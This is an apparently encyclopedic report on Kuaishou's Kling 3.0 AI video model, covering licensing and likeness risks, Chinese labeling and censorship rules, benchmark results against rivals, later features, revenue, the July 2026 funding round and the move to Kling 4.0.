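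Filmmakers must also consider the risk, since distributors usually want proof that a film infringes nobody's rights. The contract for the paid API of 可灵 AI, Kling's Chinese name, allows the company to revise the terms and treats use of the service as consent to the changes. A production that plans to sell a film for years should therefore keep a copy of the terms it accepted.

Adobe offers Kling in Firefly to individual subscribers but not on team or enterprise plans. It restricts Chinese models in general this way, so the policy is not a judgment on Kling 3.0, but it keeps the model from many of the agencies and studios that Kuaishou wants as customers.

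### Faces and voices

Kling 3.0 can copy a voice or a character from a few seconds of speech or video, and most actors and many private people have published far more than that online. Kling AI requires the consent of the person recorded, but this rule depends on the user's honesty unless the service also verifies consent, for example by asking the person to read out a random sentence.

The model's copies of faces and voices are often inexact, which offers some protection, but a copy that isn't good enough for a film may still fool someone who watches it once on a phone.

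Disputes over likenesses have already reached Chinese courts. *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* (Li, 2026) reports that Zhao sued the operator of the short-drama app Hongguo and its parent company, Douyin, after users posted clips of AI-generated characters who looked and sounded like her. The case is scheduled for November. At least five other well-known actors have been involved in similar disputes. Zhao is suing companies that distribute the dramas, and nothing connects her case with Kling.

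China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 1, 2025. Services must place a visible notice on the opening frame of a video and near the player, and record the content's origin in the file's metadata. If a user asks for a version without the visible notice, the service can provide it, but the user becomes responsible for labeling it and the service must keep a record for at least six months. The rules cover services for the public in China, so they don't necessarily apply to Kling's international site.

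On its page about Kling AI, Adobe says it automatically attaches Content Credentials to work from Firefly. These name the model and describe how the user made the file. This metadata is useful to an honest publisher, but a copy made by filming the screen won't contain it.

### Political censorship

The evidence of censorship in Kling comes from its first version. In July 2024, TechCrunch found that Kling returned an error message for prompts about subjects such as democracy in China and the Tiananmen Square protests. The filter seemed to check only the text, because Kling would animate a portrait of Xi Jinping as long as the prompt didn't name him.

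Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests on Kling 3.0. Kuaishou probably still filters political content, since Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". But the filter may have become stricter or looser, and it has more to check than in 2024 because users can now supply a political figure as an element or have a character speak a slogan in any of five languages.

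This kind of filter could block a historical drama as easily as a propaganda clip. Filmmakers planning a protest scene should test a few prompts on the service they intend to use before they build a project around the model, because platforms that resell Kling may apply their own filters.

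## Controlled tests against rivals, from April 2026

Public votes rank Kling 3.0 below Seedance 2.0, but they don't show whether a clip lost because of a stiff walk, a missing sound or an ignored instruction. In a controlled test, every model gets the same prompts and judges score the clips on named criteria. ByteDance published a very detailed test in April 2026. University researchers published a test of physics in May and a test of combined references in September.

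### ByteDance's scores for Kling 3.0

ByteDance developed its benchmark with experts from the media industry and describes it in *Seedance 2.0*. Software measured objective qualities such as stable motion. In a blind review, experts, including people from advertising and game production, judged subjective qualities such as aesthetics. Scores run from 1 to 5, and ByteDance considers a clip usable if it scores 3 or higher. The table shows the average scores for text-to-video generation.

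| Criterion | Kling 3.0 | Kling 2.6 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.10 | 2.72 | 2.69 | 2.73 | 3.75 |
| Following the prompt (picture) | 2.78 | 2.39 | 2.81 | 2.59 | 3.43 |
| Aesthetics | 3.36 | 3.21 | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.67 |
| Sound quality | 2.74 | 2.46 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 3.63 |
| Match of sound and picture | 2.78 | 2.67 | 2.65 | 2.54 | 3.75 |
| Following the prompt (sound) | 2.54 | 2.00 | 2.92 | 2.24 | 3.56 |

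Kling 3.0 beat both Kling 2.6 and Veo 3.1 in every row. Sora 2 Pro was clearly better than Kling 3.0 at following instructions about sound.

The percentages ByteDance published with these averages imply that Kling's scores come from 326 clips for the picture and 224 for the sound. For example, 82.82% of its clips had usable motion, which is 270 out of 326. The percentages also show how widely the scores vary, which puts the standard error of Kling's picture averages at about 0.04 or 0.05. Sora 2 Pro's 0.03 lead in following the prompt is therefore within the margin of error, but Kling's 0.37 lead over Veo in motion is far too large to be chance. The same arithmetic gives only 315 picture clips for Sora and 289 for Veo, perhaps because their content filters refused some prompts.

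On ByteDance's prompts, which may be harder than everyday ones, only 54% of Kling 3.0's clips followed the instructions about sound well enough to be usable. At that rate, a user needs about 1.9 attempts per usable clip, so a 15-second scene at 1080p costs at least 333 credits instead of 180. Clips that fail for other reasons would raise the cost further.

Kling 3.0 was clearly weak at lettering. It scored 2.00 for following prompts that asked for overlaid or creative text, while Sora 2 Pro scored 2.91 and 3.00. These clips were generated from text alone, so the scores don't measure how well Kling preserves a logo from an uploaded picture. Kling 3.0 did best with emotions and facial expressions, scoring 3.64 for motion and 3.43 for following the prompt.

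### Singing, background sound and languages

ByteDance reported that Kling 3.0 scored lower than Kling 2.6 in two categories of sound quality. It averaged 2.71 for singing and rap, down from 3.14, and 2.33 for background sound, down from 2.78.

Both findings rest on very few clips. Each published score is an average of whole numbers, so its fractional part suggests how many clips were averaged. The scores fit seven clips for singing and nine for background sound, and the sizes of all 17 sound categories, worked out the same way, add up to exactly 224. With those clip counts, Kling 3.0 earned 19 points for singing against 22 for Kling 2.6, and 21 against 25 for background sound, so one bad clip could explain most of either loss.

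When the models started from an image, Kling 3.0 scored higher than Kling 2.6 in both categories, with 3.30 against 2.67 for singing and 2.80 against 1.60 for background sound. Together, the two results don't show a general decline.

ByteDance also weighted the test toward Chinese. Of the 224 sound clips, 51 tested Chinese dialects, conversations, variety shows or opera, and only 12 tested English. This mix probably lowered the averages of Sora and Veo, the two American models. Although Kling AI advertises several dialects, Kling 3.0 scored only 1.86 for following instructions about Chinese dialects and accents, the same as Sora 2 Pro, while Seedance 2.0 scored 2.91.

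In the clips that started from an image, Kling 3.0 scored 1.71 for following instructions in Indonesian. This fits Kling AI's statement that the model translates unsupported languages into English. But the model scored 3.00 in both Portuguese, which is also unsupported, and Spanish, which is supported. It may be able to speak some Portuguese, but the Portuguese score comes from only about eight clips.

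### Images, edits and the tester's interest

Kling came closest to Seedance 2.0 in preserving a starting image, which matters because most of its users start from one. It scored 3.18 against Seedance's 3.31, and about 91% of both models' clips were usable on this criterion. It scored lower for motion, at 2.80 against 3.35. The motion gap was largest in combat scenes with visual effects, where Kling 3.0 scored 2.25, below both Seedance (3.63) and the older Kling 2.6 (2.63). 302.AI had also noticed errors in Kling's fast movement.

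ByteDance tested Video 3.0 Omni on edits and references. Omni was better than Kling O1 at leaving the rest of a clip unchanged during an edit, scoring 3.09 against 2.78, though Seedance reached 3.75. O1 scored highest at carrying out the requested edit, with 2.29 on a scale from 1 to 3, followed by Omni with 2.24 and Seedance with 2.20. When applying the movement from a video to a start frame, Omni preserved that frame far better than Seedance, scoring 4.31 against 2.71 out of 5. ByteDance attributes this to Omni hardly changing the first frame while producing weaker movement afterwards.

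ByteDance published results in which its own model lost, which makes selective reporting less likely but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The company chose the prompts and criteria, and it had used an earlier version of the benchmark before Seedance 2.0, so its engineers knew what would score well. ByteDance also asked evaluators to tell Seedance clips from real footage and used the results to adjust the model's look. All this could widen Seedance's lead. Kuaishou's December test of O1 had the same weakness.

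ByteDance's scores are more trustworthy for comparing Kling 3.0 with Kling 2.6, Sora and Veo than with ByteDance's own Seedance 2.0. Artificial Analysis, *MSBench* and *CAST-Bench* independently support the finding that Seedance 2.0 beats Kling 3.0, but the size of the lead on each criterion depends on ByteDance's own test.

### Physics in sound and picture

*Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that generate sound and picture together. The researchers, from three American universities, wrote 321 prompts. Of these, 268 describe scenes that follow the laws of physics, such as a ringing alarm clock placed in a foam-lined box, where the ringing should become quieter as the lid closes. The other 53 deliberately break those laws, for example by asking for a cat that opens its mouth and barks.

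Three people rated each clip by answering yes-or-no questions written for that prompt. A clip fails on physics if it gets a single "no" on any of three criteria: plausible movement, plausible sound, and agreement between the two. For instance, when someone walks indoors through a heavy door, the outside noise has to drop at the moment the door closes.

Seedance 2.0 had the highest pass rate, 66.0%, and Kling 3.0 Omni passed 34.3%. A pass required meeting all three criteria, which makes the gap look larger than it would on each criterion alone. A model that met each criterion 70% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time. To pass 66% of the time, it would need to meet each one only about 87% of the time. These per-criterion figures illustrate the rule and don't estimate the models' actual scores, because errors probably occur together.

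The paper opens with two of Omni's failures. In a scene where someone turns up a loudspeaker, Omni added a speaker membrane and gave it a vibrating noise. In the alarm clock scene, it drew a clock with six hands, and the ringing stopped completely when the box closed.

Omni passed 10 of the 53 prompts that break the laws of physics (18.9%), a rate 45% lower than its rate on physics overall. The other leading commercial models fell by up to 69%, so this weakness isn't specific to Kling. A model that has learned the rules should be able to break them on request, whereas one that has only learned what usually goes together will tend to make a cat meow even when the prompt asks for a different sound.

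There is less evidence on scientific reasoning. *Sci-VBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Kling 2.6 but not 3.0. It asked models to show processes from 60 subjects, using prompts that did not describe the outcome. Experts gave Kling 2.6 a score of 3.49 out of 5 for picture quality but 1.65 for scientific correctness, while Seedance 2.0 scored 3.73 and 2.68. Kling 2.6 scored lower than 3.0 in most of ByteDance's physics categories, so its result here may understate what 3.0 can do.

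Newer generators still struggle with physics. *PhyRubric* (2026), a November test that didn't include Kling, scored Seedance 2.5 at 44.2% and Veo 3.1 at 36.2%. It also found that many earlier tests can't penalize a clip for bad physics if the clip never shows the requested event. Cui and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking about the specific change that should occur.

### ORAV: combining several references

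*ORAV* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Tsinghua University, tests how well models combine references, which the public rankings do not. Each of its 380 tasks consists of written instructions and two to ten images, videos or sound recordings. In one task, the model has to show a man from a photograph performing a basketball dunk from a video, copying the original player's movement but leaving out the player, and set the scene on a covered outdoor court at dusk.

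The judge was OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It compared two clips at a time, using frames sampled eight times a second and written notes on the sound from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. On 38 tasks that five human experts also judged, it agreed with 86% of their clear preferences, compared with 72% for a simpler AI judge. Neither OpenAI nor Google had a video model in the test, so the judge wasn't rating its own maker's product. The researchers didn't validate it for fine timing, so the results are weak evidence about lip synchronization.

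| Model | Strength | Expected win rate against a random opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | +0.70 | 68.4% |
| Seedance 2.0 | +0.48 | 62.7% |
| MiniMax H3 | +0.15 | 54.0% |
| Wan 3.0 | −0.56 | 35.0% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | −0.77 | 29.9% |

The researchers added ties to the Bradley-Terry model that Artificial Analysis also uses. If *λ*(A) and *λ*(B) are the strengths of two models, on a logarithmic scale, the chance that A wins is

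*P*(A wins) = e^*λ*(A) / (e^*λ*(A) + e^*λ*(B) + *ν*·e^((*λ*(A) + *λ*(B))/2))

where *ν* accounts for ties. The formula for B has the same denominator, so the tie term cancels out when only decided comparisons count. A's share of those is

1 / (1 + e^−(*λ*(A) − *λ*(B)))

The difference between Seedance 2.5 and Omni is 0.70 + 0.77 = 1.47, which gives Seedance 2.5 a predicted win rate of 1 / (1 + 0.23), or 81%. This is close to its actual win rate of 82% excluding ties, from 253 wins, 57 losses and 16 ties.

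### The two scores below 8%

The researchers also calculated win rates by type of reference. Omni's win rate was highest on tasks with music (42%) and movement (41%), and between 27% and 30% for people, objects, scenes, styles and camera movements. It was only 7.5% on tasks with a speech recording and 7.7% on tasks with a visual effect to imitate.

The speech result comes mainly from the test setup. The version of Omni the researchers used had no separate input for sound, so they attached each recording to a video as its soundtrack and told the model to keep the original sound. The tasks asked for new words in the recorded voice, but Omni played back the recording in all 79 speech clips. The test didn't measure the voice binding that Kling AI offers through saved elements. ByteDance tested Omni with a picture and a voice recording, and Omni scored 2.11 out of 3 for following the task, not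 far below Seedance 2.0's 2.29.

The same workaround may have helped Omni with music, since some tasks asked the model to keep the original recording.

The largest group of visual-effects tasks combined a person, a scene and an effect, with no sound recording. Omni's win rate there was only 8.8%, though the exact percentage is uncertain because the group has only 12 tasks. Missing sound input therefore can't explain the score for visual effects. A more likely reason is that Omni lacks the function, since ByteDance had listed references for visual effects as unsupported.

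The researchers recalculated the overall ranking using only the 259 tasks without sound recordings that all five models completed, to see how much the sound problem had affected it. Omni's win rate rose from 30% to 36%, and it moved up to fourth place, just ahead of Wan 3.0. MiniMax H3, in third place, was still well ahead at 49%.

Much of the remaining gap arose because Omni copied too much from its references. In one task, two people from photographs were supposed to dance a foxtrot in an empty ballroom, but a dancer from the reference video stood in the foreground of Omni's clip for about three seconds. The judge called Omni's clips unusable in 32% of its verdicts, compared with 2% for Seedance 2.5 and 44% for Wan 3.0. Omni's rate was 31% on tasks with a reference video, so the speech workaround wasn't the main cause.

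Omni could copy a movement accurately. In the basketball task, it reproduced the player's split legs and lowered ball, both of which Seedance 2.5 missed.

Omni still had trouble with faces when given reference photographs. Face-recognition software scored their average similarity to the reference faces at 0.234, compared with 0.332 to 0.360 for the other four models. On a broader measure of the whole subject, Omni came second, almost level with Seedance 2.5. *MSBench* had found weak face consistency without references, and the new result suggests that reference pictures don't fully solve the problem. The face measure is rather rough, because the researchers didn't align the faces before comparing them.

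Omni returned a video for all 380 tasks, a practical advantage that the ranking doesn't reflect. Seedance 2.5 failed to deliver 18 videos and Seedance 2.0 failed to deliver 21, mostly because of content rules and similar service restrictions.

### How the test design changes the gap

Seedance 2.0 is the best model for comparing the tests because it came out in the same month as Kling 3.0 and appears in all three. It won each time, but by different margins. Artificial Analysis' June text-to-video ratings imply that it would win 66% of votes against Omni. It won 80% of decided comparisons in ORAV. Without sound recordings, the strengths imply 74%.

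References therefore seem to have widened the gap, even though Kuaishou designed Omni to use them. The judges may explain some of the difference, since Artificial Analysis used people and ORAV used an AI model that put the written task ahead of general picture quality. A clip with beautiful light but the wrong dancer might do well with viewers who don't see the reference video, but not with a judge who does.

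Sound had a similar effect in the physics results. ByteDance's motion scores for natural and physical events put Seedance 2.0 ahead by 0.14 to 0.67 points on a five-point scale. Cui and colleagues also required correct sound, and Seedance's pass rate was nearly twice Omni's. The all-or-nothing rule explains part of that gap, but the result also fits Kling's missing sounds in *CAST-Bench*.

Kling 3.0 beat Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 on most of ByteDance's criteria, but it had the advantage of being newer, since both rivals date from the autumn of 2025. It came last in ORAV, where three of its four rivals were newer: Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3 and Wan 3.0. Age alone doesn't explain that result, however. Omni lost to Seedance 2.0 by 250 comparisons to 64, yet it was slightly stronger than the newer Wan 3.0 on tasks without sound recordings.

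## March to November 2026: later additions, funding and Kling 4.0

Kuaishou added Motion Control to the 3.0 series in early March 2026 and 4K video on April 23. Outside developers got access to the models during the spring. In July, Kuaishou raised about $2.8 billion for Kling as a separate business. By the time it released Kling 4.0 in October, Kling's growth had slowed sharply and ByteDance had brought out a newer rival.

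### Motion Control

Motion Control makes a character in a still picture repeat the movements and facial expressions of a person in a video. A user could film a dance in the kitchen, upload a picture of an astronaut, and get a clip of the astronaut doing the same dance on the moon. The prompt can change the background. Users without a suitable video can choose a movement from Kling's library.

Omni's editing functions also start from footage, but they keep most of it. Motion Control uses the video only as a skeleton and generates a new scene around it, according to Artlist's *Kling 3.0 Motion Control*.

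Motion Control first came with Video 2.6, and Kuaishou credited it with bringing Kling to people who weren't professional creators. Kling AI's *Motion Control* (2026), a guide dated March 5, presents steadier faces as the main improvement in version 3.0. Users can now bind an element to the character, but the element supplies only the face, not the hair, makeup or clothes. Kling AI recommends reference images that match the planned performance. For a character who smiles while turning in a full circle, it suggests smiling pictures from the front and both sides, plus one looking up and one looking down.

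The action video should be a single continuous shot of 3 to 30 seconds, with the whole body and head visible and no very fast movement. Kling AI lists these limits under version 2.6 and gives no separate ones for 3.0. The generated clip is normally as long as the action video, so it could run for twice the usual 15 seconds. If the movement is too complicated, the model may use only part of it, and Kling AI doesn't refund the credits. In professional mode, 30 seconds cost 360 credits (12 per second), compared with 240 for version 2.6.

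Binding a face also restricts the camera. It works only in the mode where the character faces the same way as the person in the action video, and in that mode the camera follows the action video too. Kling AI advises against camera movement in that video, so a clip with a bound face will usually have a fixed camera. The other mode lets the prompt control the camera.

### Access for developers

At the February launch, The Decoder found no details about an API. Kling AI later announced in its developer documentation that the 3.0 series was "now fully available" and listed the two video models, the two image models and Motion Control. The announcement is undated, but it can't predate Motion Control 3.0. Picsart, a photo and video editing service, reports that the 4K mode reached the API on April 23, so developers had access to Video 3.0 by then.

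In the second quarter, Kuaishou released Kling 3.0 Turbo, which it described as faster and cheaper to use. It also let AI agents operate Kling through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to other software, or through a tool that takes typed commands (Kuaishou, 2026). An agent could then go through a list of fifty products and order a clip for each without anyone opening Kling's website.

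### 4K video

Kling AI launched 4K video, with frames of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, on April 23 (Kling AI, 2026). According to a post by the design platform Freepik that Kling AI (2026) shared, 4K is a new setting for the existing 3.0 video models and works for clips of 3 to 15 seconds made from text, an image or references.

Kling AI calls the output "native" 4K because the detail comes from the generation process, not from enlarging a finished 720p or 1080p clip. The difference matters most for faces. Wonder Studios, one of the early users Kling AI quotes, complained that external upscalers tend to change the characters.

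As with Omni's 4K images, "native" could still mean that a second network within Kling's own system adds some of the detail. Kling AI's claim to be the "world's first" also depends on what it means by "native", since Google already listed 4K output for Veo 3.1.

Wes Walker, whose studio Obsidian makes luxury advertising, praised the 4K clips but said his team also used a tool to increase their bit depth. An 8-bit video has 256 brightness levels for each color, and a 10-bit video has 1,024. The extra levels help prevent visible bands in a sky or on a dim wall when an editor adjusts the colors.

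### Revenue

Kling's revenue almost doubled in the quarter when version 3.0 came out, then grew much more slowly. The figures up to June come from Kuaishou's results, and the last is a forecast by stockbrokers, reported in DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*, a column critical of Kuaishou.

| Quarter | Kling's revenue | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | RMB340 million | – |
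| January–March 2026 | Over RMB650 million | About +91% |
| April–June 2026 | Over RMB850 million | About +31% |
| July–September 2026 | About RMB850 million (forecast) | About 0% |

Kuaishou emphasized Kling's year-on-year revenue growth, which was more than 300% in the first quarter and more than 200% in the second. These figures obscure an early slowdown, because average monthly revenue from April to June was hardly higher than in March. Kuaishou (2026) put annualized revenue in March at "approximately" $500 million, though press reports often say it exceeded that amount. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Kling earned about $42 million in March. Multiplying the second quarter's RMB850 million by four also gives about $500 million at July's exchange rate.

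Version 3.0 probably contributed to the jump early in the year, but the results don't separate its revenue from that of older models or of Motion Control.

Kuaishou does not appear to have published Kling's revenue for the third quarter. 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026), a long summary of the results, describes Kling's new functions but does not give its revenue. The brokers' forecast is the best available substitute, although the DoNews column makes at least one mistake, treating Vanchin, Kuaishou's cloud service for AI models, as part of Kling.

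The same column reports that Kling lost about RMB1.9 billion in 2025, almost twice its revenue that year. Kuaishou planned capital spending of RMB26 billion for 2026, up from about RMB11 billion, mostly on computing power for Kling and its other large models, according to 每经网's *快手三季报B面* (2026).

### The funding round of July

After press reports in May about outside funding and a separate stock market listing for Kling, Kuaishou's *Voluntary Announcement* (2026) confirmed that the company was interested in outside investment. Kuaishou signed the funding agreements on July 2. Yicai Global's *China’s Kuaishou to Spin Off Kling AI, Seek Up to USD3 Billion* reported that the lead investors promised RMB13.8 billion and 15 others promised RMB5.2 billion. The total was RMB19 billion ($2.8 billion).

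Caixin Global's *Kuaishou Secures Nearly $3 Billion for AI Video Unit* (2026) gives Kling a valuation of $15 billion before the investment and a fundraising target of $3 billion. Reaching the target would bring the valuation to $18 billion and give the new investors 16.7% of the business. Kuaishou told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its stake in Kling could fall from 100% to about 68.33%. The remaining 15% is for share incentive plans. Kuaishou keeps control and continues to include Kling's results in its accounts.

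According to Jiang's *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong* (2026), the investors included Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud division, along with state funds and film companies such as Huace. Alibaba thus invested in a competitor of its own video models. Tencent already owned shares in Kuaishou and sold about 273 million of them four days after the agreements, according to Kuaishou's *Disposal of Shares by a Shareholder* (2026).

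Kuaishou's *Updates to the Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions* (2026) records that more investors joined the funding round on August 31. DoNews reports that the round closed on October 30 with about RMB19.8 billion received, and that Kling plans to apply for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027.

By late September, the stock market valued all of Kuaishou at about $17 billion, less than the $18 billion at which investors had valued Kling alone. Kuaishou's shares had fallen more than 60% in a year. At the investors' valuation, its 68.33% stake in Kling was worth $12.3 billion, which left $4.7 billion for its video app, advertising and online shopping. In the first half of 2026, those businesses had produced nearly all of Kuaishou's revenue and an adjusted profit of RMB7.3 billion after Kling's costs.

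Shareholders may have expected the main business to shrink or doubted the $18 billion valuation. The two valuations also measure different things, because Kling's investors received redemption rights, which usually let investors demand their money back under agreed conditions. Buyers of Kuaishou's listed shares have no such protection.

Kuaishou's main business got worse. The company lost RMB960 million in the third quarter, and its shares fell 11.3% to HK$20.42 on November 20, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026). Citi's target price in February had been HK$95. Kuaishou bought back shares between July and September at an average of about HK$36, based on figures in ITBear's transcript of its investor call, *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026).

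### Sora leaves, Seedance moves ahead

OpenAI's decision to close Sora removed one of Kling's best-known competitors. In *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, 杨 writes that some of Sora's users worldwide moved to Chinese services and that Kling benefited for a while. ByteDance then took the lead, and after it released Seedance 2.5 in July, many creators made that model their first choice. Alibaba and MiniMax attracted others with lower prices.

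After these changes, customers who wanted the best result had a reason to choose Seedance, and those who wanted a cheap one could use MiniMax H3, which in October ranked higher than Kling 3.0 at less than half the price. Kuaishou addressed cost with Kling 3.0 Turbo, but Turbo did not make clips longer, while Seedance could by then generate 30 seconds at a time. DoNews reports that nearly 95% of the short-drama industry used Seedance, but gives no source for the figure.

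Kling also lost senior engineers. Zhang Di, who led its development, left in 2025. The column reports that Li Han, who took charge of Kling's underlying models in late June, left in November.

### What version 4.0 changed

Kuaishou announced Kling 4.0 on September 28 and that day let some subscribers try Flash, a faster, cheaper version. The full model came out on October 15, and the API opened on October 28. Kling Image 4.0 followed on November 17.

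The table compares the 3.0 series with its successors. The video details come from two articles. *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成* (杨, 2026) reproduces Kuaishou's list of features, and *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出* (杨, 2026) covers the release. The image details come from TechNode's *Kuaishou launches Kling Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026).

| | 3.0 series | 4.0 models | Limit it addresses |
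|---|---|---|---|
| Longest clip | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | Longer scenes had to be split |
| References | Omni: 7 images or elements, or 4 with one video | 15 in total, with up to 10 images, 5 videos and 7 subjects | Only one video at a time |
| Fixed frames | Start and end | Up to 10 keyframes | No control over exact frames in between |
| Sound | Native audio | Native audio in stereo | Little sense of where a sound comes from |
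| Languages | 5 | At least 9, including Portuguese, German, French and Hindi | Other languages came out as English |
| Largest still image | 4K | 8K | Size of sharp prints |
| Coordinated images | 2 to 9 | Up to 10 | Length of a storyboard |

Keyframes may be the most useful change for people who plan their shots. In the earlier bicycle courier example, the user could place all four approved pictures at set points in one clip with continuous sound. Ten keyframes spread evenly over 30 seconds would be about 3.3 seconds apart, so the model would have far less to fill in between them than between a start and an end frame 15 seconds apart.

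The new references include voices, and some are designed for professional pipelines. Users can supply an animation of untextured 3D models, or a depth video, which records how far each point is from the camera. A director can plan the positions and the camera's path in 3D software, then use Kling to generate the appearance. The team behind *Born of the Tide* had also used 3D layouts to set its compositions.

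For 4.0, Kuaishou concentrated on fast action and large camera movements, and presented emotional acting as an existing strength of Kling. That matches ByteDance's test of version 3.0, which got some of its best scores for emotions and some of its worst for combat. Kuaishou's claims that 4.0 is more stable have not yet been independently confirmed. Doubling the video length also makes it harder to keep characters consistent, since they have twice as long to change.

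In October, Kuaishou described extending a clip to two minutes as "coming soon", and the launch article referred to 4K in the future tense. If Kling 4.0 lacked 4K on October 15, its maximum resolution was lower than its predecessor's. The DoNews column listed 4K among the functions of 4.0 by November 20.

For still images, the tenth picture in a series makes little difference. Better lettering would matter more, since Curious Refuge found confused text in images from 3.0. Kuaishou says Image 4.0 can place up to 2,000 characters in one picture, in seven languages and more than 70 commercial fonts. If 8K again doubles the length of each side, a square picture has about 67 million pixels and prints sharply at a width of 69 centimeters.

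Cheng Yixiao told investors on November 19 that Kling's billings had risen since the release, with growth from both API customers and paying professionals (罗, 2026, *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升*). He gave no amount in that report. When a customer pays for a year in advance, billings rise immediately, but the revenue is spread over the following months.

### Whether 3.0 is still available

Kling 3.0 remained on sale after Kling 4.0 came out. On a help page updated on November 10, Adobe still listed Video 3.0, Video 3.0 Omni and the older 2.5 Turbo for Firefly's video editor. Elsewhere on its site, Adobe now directs new users to Kling 4.0. Kuaishou does not appear to have announced a date for withdrawing the 3.0 series, but a production that depends on it should finish any shots that must match existing footage while the model is still available.
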